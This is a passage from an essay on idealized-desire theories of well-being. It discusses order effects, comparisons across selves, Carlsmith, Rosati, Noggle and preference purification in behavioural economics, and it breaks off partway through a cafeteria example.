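An example with invented numbers shows how order alone can reverse a preference. A woman is deciding whether to live alone or in company. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to solitude. She prefers to live alone when w is above 0.5 and in company when it is below 0.5. She starts at 0.5.

She then hears two accurate accounts. One describes a hermit's life and moves her weight w halfway to 1, so it becomes (w + 1)/2. The other describes the life of a host whose house is always full and moves her weight halfway to 0, so w becomes w/2.

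| Order | Start | After the first account | After the second | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermit, then host | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Company |
| Host, then hermit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | Solitude |

She has heard the same facts in both cases and ends up with opposite preferences.

More reflection wouldn't help her. If she hears the two accounts repeatedly, ending each round with the host, her weight at the end of each round approaches one third. If she ends each round with the hermit, it approaches two thirds. After enough rounds, her weight depends on which account she heard last and hardly at all on where she started.

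One might object that the woman is reasoning badly by giving extra weight to whatever she heard last. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, avoids this mistake because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by some factor, and the product is the same in any order. The woman could similarly take an equal average of her starting weight of 0.5, the hermit's 1 and the host's 0, which is 0.5 in either order.

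But she gets 0.5 only because she gave the two accounts equal weight. If she counted the hermit's account twice, she would get 0.625. With beliefs, the weight of a piece of evidence depends on how likely it would be if the hypothesis were true. Desires have no obvious counterpart to this unless there is already a truth about which life is better for her, and a subjectivist can't assume one. Shemmer argues that we can't say what it would be rational for a person to want without specifying a particular way she could rationally acquire the desire. If he is right, we can't avoid the problem by ignoring how she acquires it.

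Order matters a great deal in the illustration, but real people may be less impressionable. Suppose each account moved the woman only a tenth of the way, and she started at 0.6. She would end at 0.576 if she heard about the hermit first and at 0.586 if she heard about the host first. She would prefer solitude either way, so her two idealized selves would give the same advice.

### Comparing preferences across a life

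If a woman's idealized selves at twenty-five and at sixty disagree, one natural way to decide between them is to ask which cares more. Suppose the younger self rates a life at sea 9 and a life at home 3, while the older self rates them 4 and 8. The totals are 13 for the sea and 11 for home, so the life at sea seems better for her.

However, the totals are meaningful only if a point stands for the same amount at both ages. Economists usually derive such numbers from choices between gambles, and those choices don't fix the size of the unit. We could double all the elder self's numbers, giving 8 for the sea and 16 for home, without changing anything she would choose. The totals would then be 17 for the sea and 19 for home, which puts home ahead.

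Gibbard found this difficulty in comparing one person's possible lives, and crazy88 and the co-author point out that it also arises in comparing her preferences at different times. It remains even though both selves are the same person, because the woman at sixty can't directly compare her present enthusiasm with the one she had at twenty-five. She only remembers the earlier one, perhaps as stronger or sillier than it was.

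We could give every self the same range, with 10 for her best option and 0 for her worst. If the sea and home are the only options, the two selves then tie. But this rule treats mild and passionate preferences alike, and it makes the result depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose we add prison, which the younger self rates at −21 and the elder at 0 on their original scales. The gap between the sea and home shrinks to 2 points for the younger self, because she dreads prison, but only to 5 for the elder. Home now wins, although neither self has changed her original ratings of home and the sea.

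Another approach is to ask the woman whether she would rather be twenty-five and at sea or sixty and at home, in each case with the tastes she has at that age. People can often answer questions like this. But she has to answer at some age, and her answer may depend on her tastes then.

### Picking one self, or waiting for agreement

A theorist could give authority to only one idealized self. crazy88 and a co-author object that picking the self from one time seems ad hoc. The self at the moment of decision is the least arbitrary choice, and it fits Sidgwick's question about what a man would desire now. But then selling the house can be good for the woman when she does it and bad for her when she looks back, though nothing about the sale or its effects has changed.

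We might prefer the self that idealization has changed least. The actual person would understand her most easily and would probably find her advice the least strange. In the illustration this rule doesn't select one self, because 0.375 and 0.625 are equally far from 0.5. In less simple cases, it is hard to say what counts as a small change. One informed version of a man might keep his religion and lose interest in all his hobbies, while another keeps the hobbies and loses the religion. Counting desires would favour the second version, but the man's religion may matter more to him than all his hobbies. More basically, we idealized the man because his present desires may be mistaken, so it isn't clear why staying close to them should count in a self's favour.

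It seems safer to count something as good for a person only if all her idealized selves would want it for her. For example, every informed version of the thirsty woman would want her not to drink the bleach.

Requiring agreement works badly where people most want advice. If one informed self would choose the sea, the theory doesn't imply that staying at home is better for the woman. A single odd self can also veto something that hundreds of others want. If one way of learning all the facts would leave her numb and indifferent to everything, hardly anything would be good for her. We could require only that nearly all the selves agree, but then we would have to count them.

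### Combining their advice

One way to count the idealized selves' preferences is to let them vote, as in the parliamentary model. The first difficulty is that majority voting doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose a woman has three idealized selves, who each rank a life at sea, in town and on a farm.

- The first ranks them sea, town, farm.
- The second ranks them town, farm, sea.
- The third ranks them farm, sea, town.

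Two of the three prefer the sea to the town, two prefer the town to the farm, and two prefer the farm to the sea. Whichever life she picks, a majority prefers another. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

*Against utilitarianism* summarizes a master's thesis by Stephen Campbell, who proposes comparing lives in pairs and using points to break ties and cycles. He thinks the resulting ranking can be accurate without being perfectly precise, and he hopes the selves will converge. But if each self here gives 2 points to her first choice and 1 to her second, every life gets 3, so the points leave the lives tied, even though they do settle many elections.

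It is also unclear who should have a vote. If each order in which the woman could learn the facts produces a separate voter, ten facts produce 3,628,800 voters. Splitting one fact into two would increase the number to 39,916,800 and might change the majority, although she would know nothing new. We could instead give one vote to each distinct outlook, but then an outlook that results from almost every order would count no more than one that results from a single unusual order.

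Even a clear result may not mean much to the person it concerns. Suppose most of her idealized selves want her to move to the coast, some because they love solitude and others because they love the summer crowds, but no single reason has majority support. She may wonder why she should care what the majority prefers. Subjectivists who want a person's good to connect with what she cares about should take this doubt seriously.

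### Letting the actual self choose

The person's actual self could also make the decision. On this proposal, if she could meet all her idealized selves, she would choose one to trust, and what is good for her is whatever that self would want for her. The chosen self acts as a trustee, using its own judgement to look after her interests rather than simply carrying out her instructions.

One objection is that we idealize in the first place because the actual self has poor judgement. The reply is that every candidate is already well informed and reasons well, so none will advise her to do something plainly harmful, such as drinking bleach. The actual self decides only between options that information and reasoning leave open. People do something similar when they choose a role model, or turn down a promotion because they don't want to become the kind of person who would succeed in the job.

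The proposal also allows that a person can go wrong later. Suppose she commits to following the idealized self who wants her to become a doctor, but two years into her training starts to live as her musical self would have advised. She can't justify the change by pointing out that the musician was once an equally good candidate. Her idealized selves are now versions of a woman who has made that commitment and trained for two years, and perhaps none of them would want her to leave medicine.

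The proposal gives a single answer only if the actual self would make a definite choice, and this is doubtful. The woman at 0.5 has no preference between solitude and company, so she may have none between the self at 0.375 and the self at 0.625. If she met the lover of solitude after a noisy party, she might choose that one. The order in which she meets the candidates and the way they introduce themselves could affect her, just as the hermit's and the host's stories did. She would also need to understand lives she has never lived, which was hard even for the advisors and would be harder for her because she is not idealized.

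Choosing among a person's idealized selves by her present values doesn't make the theory strictly circular. It explains what is good for her partly by what she now prefers, which we can find out without first knowing what is good for her. But the preference that makes the choice is left uncorrected. If she picks her most ruthless idealized self because a colleague humiliated her this morning, the choice can't count as a mistake under the theory. We could ask instead whom she would choose after calming down and learning more, but then an idealized self would be making the choice, and we would again have to decide which of her many idealized selves to use.

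### Choosing a procedure as an act of valuing

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) turns this difficulty into a general argument about idealization. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now thinks that the novel would brainwash her, but after reading it she would think that she had learned a better way to live. To say what she would value if idealized, we have to decide whether her idealized self has read it.

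One might exclude any influence that would have worked whatever its content, as a drug or a hypnotist might. Carlsmith points out that people become attached to their home towns in much this way, since they would have become attached to a different town if they had grown up there. The test would therefore exclude some ordinary affections, and it would not exclude the novel, which changes people through its content.

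Human values are tangled, and idealization is supposed to produce a coherent set from them, so we can't choose a procedure by checking whether it has preserved that set. We could do such a check if a person had a fixed set of values stored in her head, by improving her knowledge and seeing whether the values stayed the same. But Carlsmith notes that we could then simply read off the values and would have little need for an idealized self.

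If we choose an idealization procedure without consulting the person's attitudes, full information is the most plausible candidate, because a fully informed person has no facts left to learn. Yet knowing all the facts doesn't settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. Adding calm, empathy or a fondness for simple principles would help to settle it, but each addition reflects a judgement about what sort of person it is good to be.

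We could use the idealization procedure she now favours. But she may be undecided about that too, and it is unclear why her views about procedures should outrank her other attachments. Someone who finds that her favourite method of reflection would make her stop caring about her friends might reasonably blame the method. We could instead use the procedure she would favour after idealization, but then we have to say which idealization. Carlsmith compares this to telling people who disagree about the best voting system to vote on it using the best one. Requiring that a procedure win the approval of the self it produces doesn't help much, because successful brainwashing would also meet that requirement.

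Carlsmith concludes that people can't always look to a hypothetical self to find out what they value. At some point they have to decide which processes to trust, and how far. That decision is itself an act of valuing, and through it they partly make themselves into people with particular values.

The argument is more convincing about some parts of idealization than about others. Sobel's ice cream taster has a reason to clear her palate even if she doesn't especially value accuracy, because otherwise she won't be responding to the flavour she will get. So correcting a person's picture of an option doesn't seem to be just another value that she may adopt or reject. The woman has no comparable reason to hear either the host or the hermit last, and the altruist has none to read the novel or to skip it. Carlsmith also accepts that a person can choose the wrong means to something she already values,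 and that almost no plausible idealized self would want her to devote her life to eating bricks.

His conclusion is a problem for anyone who wanted a definition of a person's good. Carlsmith accepts that a choice that creates a standard is in a sense infallible, because it can't fail to meet that standard. He also says that a person may reject an idealized self even if every procedure leads to it. One of his friends worried that his own idealized self might be like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, and Carlsmith replies that the friend would be free to reject it. If Carlsmith is right, a person may consult her informed selves as advisors, but their agreement doesn't settle what is good for her.

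### Accepting that some questions have no answer

A subjectivist can instead keep the definition and accept that it sometimes gives no answer. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that Sobel demands too much precision. A definition of baldness can be acceptable even if it doesn't classify every thinning head, and a definition of well-being may likewise leave some pairs of lives unranked. The commenter proposes that two lives are incomparable if some of a person's informed selves recommend one and some recommend the other.

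When a person's informed selves disagree about which of two options is better, it doesn't follow that the options are equally good. Suppose a woman's informed selves disagree about whether she should teach or practise law. If the two careers were equally good, an extra £1,000 a year for teaching would make it the better one. But the selves who favour law would probably still favour it, so the careers would still be unranked. Some welfare economists allow for fuzzy preferences for a similar reason.

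How much the gaps matter depends on how many there are and which choices they affect. Hardly anyone would mind if a theory of their good didn't settle whether to have porridge or toast. But if a person's informed selves disagree about whether to marry, where to live and what work to do, the theory gives her little guidance on most of what shapes her life. Tossing a coin seems a poor way to make such choices, even for someone who accepts that neither option is better.

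Gaps can also lead a person to a result that is clearly worse for her. Suppose the woman has a teaching post at £31,000. She may give it up for the law, since neither is better, and later leave the law for a teaching post at £30,000, since again neither is better. Each change is permissible, but she ends up in the same job with less money. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing the second change. But someone with the same informed selves who had always been a lawyer could accept the £30,000 post without any such loss, so what it makes sense for each of them to do depends on her history as well as on what is good for her.

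## Why a person should heed an idealized version of herself

Suppose all the informed versions of a woman agree that she should teach instead of practising law. She can still ask why she should care what they want. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle 1999) quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston on this question. Johnston thinks someone who learns that an ideally placed judge would value things differently could reply "So what?" "without showing any contempt for reason or value".

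An objectivist can say that a person should heed her idealized self because it knows more about what is worth having. A subjectivist can't give this answer, so he has to explain why the idealized self's wishes have an authority that her present wishes lack.

### What a person must be able to care about

Railton required that a person's good connect with what he would find at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware. He said that a good which might fail to engage someone in any such way would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" (quoted in Hawkins 2019, *Internalism and Prudential Value*). *Internalism about a person's good* (Sarch 2010) states the general view as roughly that something can intrinsically enhance a person's well-being only if she is capable of caring about it. This condition applies only to intrinsic benefits, so a filling can be good for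 a man who could never care about fillings, because it saves him from toothache, which he does care about.

How much the requirement excludes depends on what "capable" means. If a person has to care about a thing as she is now, the requirement excludes too much. Noggle describes Dave, an unhappy loner who has never thought of getting a cat and doesn't know what good companions cats can be. A cat would make his life much richer, though he has no interest in one. If it is enough that Dave would care when fully informed, a full-information theory meets the requirement automatically, because it counts as good only what he would want then. *Against utilitarianism* mentions a 2006 dissertation in which Anton Tupa argued that idealized versions of a person can satisfy Rosati's requirement.

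Rosati's own standard lies between these, since her ordinary optimal conditions require only calm and available information, not superhuman knowledge. A severely depressed man may not care about his daughter's visits, but they can still be good for him if he would care about them once the depression lifted.

She also proposed a more elaborate version, two-tier internalism. It requires that the person would care about the thing, on behalf of her actual self, in some suitable circumstances, and that in ordinary optimal conditions she would care about what she would want in those circumstances. The second condition prevents the theorist from choosing the circumstances arbitrarily. After enough hypnosis, almost anyone might want to count blades of grass, but a calm and sensible person doesn't care what she would want after hypnosis. If she also doesn't care what she would want after becoming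 omniscient, full-information theories fail this condition.

Hawkins thinks much of the difficulty comes from ignoring time. She describes Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, feels drained by it, sees no value in it and does it only to make a living. It is very hard to believe that writing is intrinsically good for Samia now. Hawkins concludes that a person must respond in some positive way to a good she already has, or would have done so if she had been aware of it. But she doesn't extend this to goods that are merely possible. The best choice for someone may require her to change a great deal, and she may not recognize it as good at all beforehand. On this view, getting a cat could be good for Dave even if he doesn't feel drawn to one today, as long as he would enjoy its company once it lived with him.

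### Rosati's argument from caring

*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) begins with choices between very different lives, such as one that develops a person's intellect and one that develops her empathy. To understand both, her advisor may need capacities that she lacks. For example, the advisor of the woman who freely points out her friends' faults has to empathize with the friends, and may then want the woman to be gentler. If she has no empathy herself, the advisor's wish may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to order black bottom pie.

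The difference between what the woman and her advisor care about does little to weaken her reason to heed the advisor. A doctor may care about a patient's blood pressure when the patient doesn't, and the patient may still take the pills because he trusts her to look after him. Rosati's argument needs the further claim that the woman doesn't care what her advisor wants for her.

The comparison with chocolate is no stronger an objection to Railton than David's music festival was, because the advisor in Railton's theory would know that the actual man would hate the pie. Similarly, the tactless woman's advisor knows that she would get nothing out of an evening of shared feelings while she cannot share them.

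The advisor might also want the woman to be tactful because she will be lonely if her friends stop inviting her to things. The woman doesn't need empathy to care about that. Or the advisor might want it for the friends' sake, but that wish is moral and doesn't show what is good for the woman.

Rosati's argument is strongest when the advisor wants the woman to become empathetic because a life of close sympathy would be better for her. The woman can't appreciate this advice unless she is already empathetic.

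A theorist might try to avoid the problem by giving the advisor more facts but no new capacities. Noggle, drawing on Rosati, explains that it is hard to stop there because some of a person's traits look like further mistakes to correct. Even after the theorist has corrected her false beliefs and supplied the facts and experiences she lacked, she may be too shy to enjoy performing comedy, or too impatient to appreciate being a parent, though she would find it rewarding if she overcame the trait.

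If the theorist corrects them all, the advisor needs ideal character traits as well as ideal knowledge. But there is no neutral way to say which traits are ideal, because traits have no standard of correctness comparable to truth for beliefs. Noggle might want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, or an M.B.A. if he became more worldly. A neutral advisor would have to consider Noggle's options from every standpoint he could come to occupy, including those of a Jesuit monk and a neo-Nazi. Noggle would be disgusted to learn that he was going to become a neo-Nazi, so it is hard to see why that possible self's desires should help determine what is good for him.

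### Better off dead

As Sobel suggested in 1994, an advisor may also lose sympathy with the actual self because the advisor's experience is so much richer. A healthy woman who imagines surviving a car crash with severe brain damage, unable to read or follow a conversation, may feel that she would rather be dead. An advisor with unlimited powers of thought, who knows the best lives the woman could have led, might feel the same about the woman's present life. On an ideal-advisor theory, death would then be good for the woman, even if she is well and enjoys her work.

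*Against utilitarianism* dismisses such worries as obvious anthropomorphism. That reply is fair if we are imagining a powerful system that ranks lives and needn't have human feelings about them. But an ideal advisor is supposed to be a version of the person, and her wishes have a claim on the actual person partly because the two are alike. If we remove every human reaction that might distort the advisor's judgement, we weaken that claim.

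Sometimes the advisor would be right to want the actual self to die. If the woman has an illness that will leave her in agony until it kills her, her advisor may recognize before she does that she would be better off dead. So we need to distinguish a correct judgement that a life is bad from one that reflects only the advisor being used to a much better life.

Hawkins distinguishes two senses in which a life can be good. In the weaker sense, its goods outweigh its bads, even if only slightly. In the stronger sense, it has a good deal of value overall and is better than most lives. Suppose death scores 0, the woman's life scores 40, and the richest life her advisor knows scores 1,000. The advisor can correctly judge that the woman's life is poor by comparison. But if her only alternative is death, the relevant comparison is between 40 and 0. A life of unrelieved agony would score below 0,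 no matter how good or bad the other lives the advisor knows are.

One way to test for the bias is to ask whether the advisor would judge differently if she had known fewer splendid lives. If she would still want the woman to die after experiencing only lives like those of the woman's neighbours, her judgement is probably based more on the woman's life than on its contrast with better ones. The same test applies to the healthy woman imagining brain damage. She may be imagining how terrible the loss would feel to her present self, while someone living with the injury might enjoy food, music and visitors without comparing life before and after it.

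However, a subjectivist can't just assume that the woman's life scores 40. If the advisor's preferences determine the scores, an advisor who prefers death to the woman's life gives that life a score below 0. To avoid this, the theorist has to either give weight to how the woman responds to her life while living it, or supply the correction for distorted advisors that Railton thought we would need.

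### Ideals the person already has

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information theories against Rosati. Beaulieu takes Rosati to argue that these theories can't properly address questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current system of motives, and her ideals may conflict with that system. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of the system, so a theorist who idealizes her motives also idealizes her ideals.

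This reply works well if the tactless woman sometimes wishes she were kinder. She may lack empathy and still have an ideal of being a considerate friend, so an advisor who wants her to develop empathy is helping her become someone she already wants to be. But if she is content to be blunt and thinks considerate people are dishonest, she has no such ideal for the advisor to appeal to.

Beaulieu also argues that the changes full information would make to a person's motives are beneficial. If he is right, she has less reason to worry that her informed self has different motives. But it is unclear who should judge whether a change is beneficial. Carlsmith's altruist and the self she would become after reading the novel disagree about whether it improved her. The advisor who thinks the woman would be better off dead may likewise regard her own high standards as an improvement.

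### Changes that leave the self intact

Noggle limits how far idealization can go. He says a hypothetical change preserves a person's integrity if and only if it preserves the concerns, attitudes and other mental states that make up her self. Integrity in this sense is separate from the metaphysical question of whether she would still exist. Noggle could become the neo-Nazi and still be numerically the same human being, but his present self couldn't identify with the result.

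Noggle pictures a person's mind as a web. At its centre are a few core desires and convictions, such as a need for love, a commitment to fairness, a religion or a plan to raise a family. These support many specific desires nearer the edge, which can change without changing who she is. He would idealize only the desires at the edge. Dave's desire for companionship is at the centre and his indifference to cats is at the edge, so we can keep his desire for companionship fixed and ask what he would want if he knew more about cats.

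This also gives subjectivists a reason to idealize, which Enoch said they lacked. Noggle thinks that theorists go wrong by treating the search for a person's good like the search for truth. A theorist of knowledge can try to remove everything peculiar to a person's point of view because truth is the same for everyone, but what makes people well off can differ from person to person. For Noggle, we correct a person's less central desires to bring them into line with what she most deeply wants. Correcting Dave's beliefs about cats replaces his indifference with a desire that better serves his desire for companionship.

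A theorist could instead count as good for a person whatever would in fact satisfy her actual desires, as Reitsma does with reasons for action. Noggle thinks this leads to the same problem. Suppose he wants a minor political career. He could get one by becoming an extreme racist and rising through the ranks of the Ku Klux Klan. On this view, that career would be good for him. We could count only the ways of satisfying a desire that involve changing for the better, but we would again have to ask which changes are ideal.

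Noggle's limit answers Rosati's argument when the woman's bluntness is close to the centre of her web. If she has built her life around saying what she thinks, an advisor who shares her core values won't want her to become a different sort of person. But if her bluntness is only a bad habit, and she deeply wants close friends, the advisor can want her to change. The limit also makes it less likely that an advisor will think her better off dead, because the advisor keeps her central attachments and doesn't judge her life as someone to whom they mean nothing.

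Noggle admits that there is no sharp line between the centre and the edge of the self. He discusses Rosati's case of a man, whom he calls Randy, who has memorized Ayn Rand's *The Virtue of Selfishness* and built his life around its principles. Randy's family find him rude and dogmatic, and he has trouble keeping friends, though he would like to be less isolated. If friendship is also one of his core values, his self is in conflict. He may have to decide which value to give up, guided by his other core values, so he is partly deciding who to be.

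Noggle distinguishes questions about a person's well-being, which take her core values for granted, from questions about which core values to have, which may call for moral ideals or an idea of an admirable life. Noggle compares the first kind to choosing a good move in chess and the second to choosing whether to play chess or checkers. This distinction has an awkward consequence for Crisp's young monk. If his core values are monastic, an advisor who shares them may not be able to say that life as a cook would be better for him, though Noggle could still say that it would be a better kind of life. But if the monk left and flourished, he might well say that leaving had been good for him, not just that he had become a better sort of person.

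Core convictions can also be false. A man might spend thirty years trying to clear his father's name, and give up a marriage and a career to do it, when his father was in fact guilty. If we correct this belief, we may destroy the project he has built his life around. If we leave it alone because it is central to him, we have to let his good depend on a mistake like the one about the glass of bleach, even though he has given up more because of it.

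### When people defer to a better-informed self

Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted for them. People often seem to care in simpler cases. In one of Loeb's examples, a person wants to see a man hanged and loses the desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Another person wants to give up philosophy to become a lifeguard, and wants it less after learning that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Neither would say "So what?" to a version of themselves who already knew these facts, because the facts bear on things they care about now.

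People also defer to others about new tastes. Noggle points out that a ski trip might be an excellent present for a woman who has no desire to ski but would love it if she tried. Much gift-giving depends on the idea that other people can know what someone would enjoy before she does. This is some evidence that Rosati's second condition is often met, since a calm person does care what she would want if she knew more about skiing.

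But it isn't evidence that people would defer about everything. Noggle observes that someone who holds a core value also believes that an ideal judge would share it. A committed pacifist who heard that his informed self was keen on war would probably doubt that this self was ideal, and assuring him that its information was complete wouldn't help much. People seem most willing to defer when they expect the better-informed self to care about roughly the same things they do. This answers Johnston's "So what?" in ordinary cases, but not in Rosati's case of the woman who is content to lack empathy. And nobody would defer to an advisor merely because the advisor found ordinary life contemptible.

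### Rejecting the requirement

A full-information theorist could also deny that a person's good has to engage her. Sarch argues that all five of Rosati's arguments for this requirement fail. He agrees with her that two-tier internalism best states the intuition behind the requirement, but argues that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with two-tier internalism.

Hedonism might conflict with the requirement. Suppose an ascetic takes pleasure in a warm bath but attaches no importance to pleasure, and would attach none however calm and well informed she was. A hedonist has to say that the pleasure is good for her anyway. If every other theory has some conflict of this kind, as Sarch claims, then either all these theories are false or the requirement is. Giving up the requirement, at least in its two-tier form, seems more reasonable. Hawkins's version might survive, because it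 requires only that a person respond positively to the goods she already has, and the ascetic does enjoy her bath.

Without the requirement, Rosati can't object to a full-information theory on the grounds that the advisor's wishes have no appeal for the woman. The advisor's contempt for ordinary lives would still be a problem, since that judgement may be mistaken whether or not the requirement is true.

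Subjectivists who give up the requirement also lose one of their main reasons for tying a person's good to her desires. If knowledge or friendship can be good for someone who could never care about it, an objective list looks much less elitist. In *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, Sarch (2009) accepts this result. He suggests that many philosophers resist objective theories because they tacitly assume some form of internalism, and he defends a theory on which both happiness and success in worthwhile projects contribute to well-being.

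Dale Dorsey argues that subjectivists who keep the requirement need more than its intuitive appeal to support it, because many other intuitions count against it. Hawkins thinks he overstates the point, since people who find the requirement compelling are rarely moved by the supposed counterexamples. She suspects that the two sides simply have different intuitions, and thinks they are unlikely to agree.

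## Correcting consumers' choices in behavioural economics

Governments have to decide on subsidies, pension rules and product bans whether or not philosophers agree about why informed desires matter. The economists who advise them have traditionally inferred people's preferences from their choices and judged policies by those preferences. This method works best if preferences are stable and don't depend on context. Behavioural economists, who study how people actually make decisions, have found many choices that don't meet this condition.

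In an experiment reported in 1990, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students a mug and asked whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, agree that having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly. But they add that we can't infer from this whether the sellers' figure is too high or the choosers' too low.

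Read and van Leeuwen (1998) found a similar effect with snacks. They let workers choose a free snack that would arrive a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, than workers who chose after lunch. This was true even when both groups would get their snacks at the same time of day.

### Preferences without the errors

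Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistent choices as mistakes. They try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had not made those mistakes, and judge policies by how well they satisfy those preferences. Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification, a name they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

In the best-known example, from Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008), a cafeteria director knows that customers tend to buy whatever she displays most prominently. She has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein want people in her position to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This is close to Harsanyi's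 definition of rational wants, except that it requires self-control where Harsanyi requires a favourable state of mind.

The appeal to people's own judgement makes the policy look less paternalistic. Infante and colleagues contrast it with a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The child wants a pleasure that the chocolate would give her, so she isn't making a mistake, and the parent overrules her. The cafeteria director, by contrast, hopes to give customers what they themselves would choose if they made no errors.

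Some errors are easy to identify. Energy suppliers may sell the same product at different tariffs, and households often fail to pick the cheapest. An economist can safely call this a mistake, since nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same electricity. The economist can rank the tariffs by price however the household sees them, but has no similar way to rank a mug against $5 or an apple against a Mars bar.

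False beliefs can also be fairly easy to correct. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person prefers more money to less, and infer his beliefs from his bets. Suppose it rains one day in ten this month, and a man would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than if it stays dry. His choice suggests that he overestimates the chance of rain, so an economist can work out what he would choose if he had the same tastes but knew the correct figure.

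### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel proposed a method that relies on choices people have actually made. As Infante and colleagues explain it, the method divides each choice situation into the objects on offer and the "ancillary conditions", features of the setting that can affect what a person chooses but that the economist treats as irrelevant to her welfare, such as the order of dishes on a counter. If a person would choose one object over another under all the ancillary conditions, the first counts as better for her. If her choice changes with the conditions, the method leaves the two unranked.

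Suppose a woman would value the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller. In either role, she would take the mug over $2 and take $10 over the mug, so the method ranks the mug above $2 and below $10. If the alternative is $5, she would take the money as a chooser but keep the mug as a seller, so the method doesn't rank the mug against $5.

Bernheim and Rangel remove some of these gaps by discarding suspect choices. A choice is suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to attend to information, process it or carry out her decision. If the woman had been a seller only while a fire alarm was ringing, they could ignore her choices as a seller. Her choices as a chooser would remain, and $5 would count as better for her than the mug. Likewise, they could discard the thirsty woman's choice of the glass of bleach, since she didn't know what was in it, and keep the choices she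 makes when bottles have accurate labels.

The method doesn't require anyone to guess what a perfect reasoner would want. But choices alone don't show which conditions impair a person's judgement. Owning the mug may distort the woman's view of it, or she may have become fond of it. An economist who discards her choices as a seller needs a reason to prefer her other choices, much as Enoch asked subjectivists for a reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones.

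### Observing people who know more

Economists can also use the choices of people who already have the relevant information as the standard. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did this for light bulbs. Compact fluorescent bulbs use much less electricity than incandescent ones, but shoppers may not know this or may not think about it in the shop. They ran two randomized experiments that gave some shoppers information about the bulbs. One experiment also compared each person's choices before and after she received the information, and the difference could serve as a measure of her error.

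An example with invented numbers shows how economists can use such measurements. Suppose a fluorescent bulb costs $3 more than an incandescent one. Ann would pay $1 extra for it before she learns about running costs and $4 extra afterwards. Ben dislikes its light and would pay nothing extra even when informed.

A subsidy of $2.50 cuts the price difference to 50 cents, so Ann buys the fluorescent bulb even if she is uninformed, and Ben still doesn't. By her informed standard, the fluorescent bulb is worth $4 more to Ann, and it costs $3 more, counting the taxpayers' share, so the subsidy produces a gain of $1. A ban on incandescent bulbs would produce the same gain for Ann, but Ben would have to pay $3 for something he doesn't value, for an overall loss of $2.

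Allcott and Taubinsky's results followed this pattern. According to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, the best subsidy was $3 a bulb, more than electricity companies typically offered. Many participants in both experiments still preferred incandescent bulbs after learning the facts, so a ban would have harmed them more than it helped others. In an earlier version of the paper, Allcott and Taubinsky (2013) concluded that lack of information and attention alone could not justify a ban. Other reasons, such as pollution, might still justify one.

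Randomization makes the informed and uninformed groups alike on average, so earlier differences in taste are unlikely to explain a difference in their choices. But to treat the informed choices as what everyone would want, we also have to assume that the information affected people only by correcting their beliefs about the bulbs. Participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Talking about electricity bills may also have made bills seem too important. Infante and colleagues quote Kahneman's maxim that nothing in life matters as much as you think while you are thinking about it. And someone who hears about the savings over a bulb's whole life may react differently from someone who hears about the monthly savings, much as Velleman's professor might react differently to daily and yearly driving times.

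In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bronnenberg and three co-authors instead used experts, comparing the headache remedies that pharmacists and other shoppers bought. Shops sell national brands alongside cheaper store brands with the same active ingredient. Pharmacists chose the national brand only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the average shopper. If the pharmacists' choices show what everyone would buy with the same knowledge, many shoppers are paying extra for a brand name that gives them no benefit.

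People aren't randomly assigned to become pharmacists, so this comparison needs a stronger assumption than the light-bulb experiments do. It assumes that pharmacists know more than the shoppers they stand in for but want the same things from a headache remedy. Researchers can compare pharmacists with people of similar income and education, but they can't rule out every difference in taste. For example, pharmacists may care less about packaging because they handle medicines all day.

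The pharmacists' knowledge could also change how well the remedy works for them. Suppose a man's headaches go away faster when he takes a brand he trusts, because he expects it to work. A pharmacist who knows that the two tablets contain the same drug may get no such benefit. The cheaper tablet would then be right for her but possibly wrong for him. This is the conditional fallacy again, since giving someone the information removes a reason he had for buying the brand. An advisor of Railton's kind would have to ask how each tablet would work for the man as he is.

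Both studies correct mainly for ignorance. They give less help with Mars bars, since the workers already knew what was in them.

### A flawless reasoner in the cafeteria

To correct more than ignorance, an economist has to say what a person would choose if she were fully informed and also reasoned perfectly. Infante and colleagues argue that this method, called purification, treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, but lapses of attention, memory and self-control in the shell stop her from acting on them. Economists try to infer those preferences from what the person actually does. They don't literally believe in such an agent, but Infante and colleagues think their method works only if people are like this.

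They test the idea with Joe, a cafeteria customer who buys cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. To find out which Joe really prefers, the cafeteria's director imagines SuperReasoner, who has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, and knows every published fact. SuperReasoner is otherwise just like Joe, and enjoys and is tempted by the same things.

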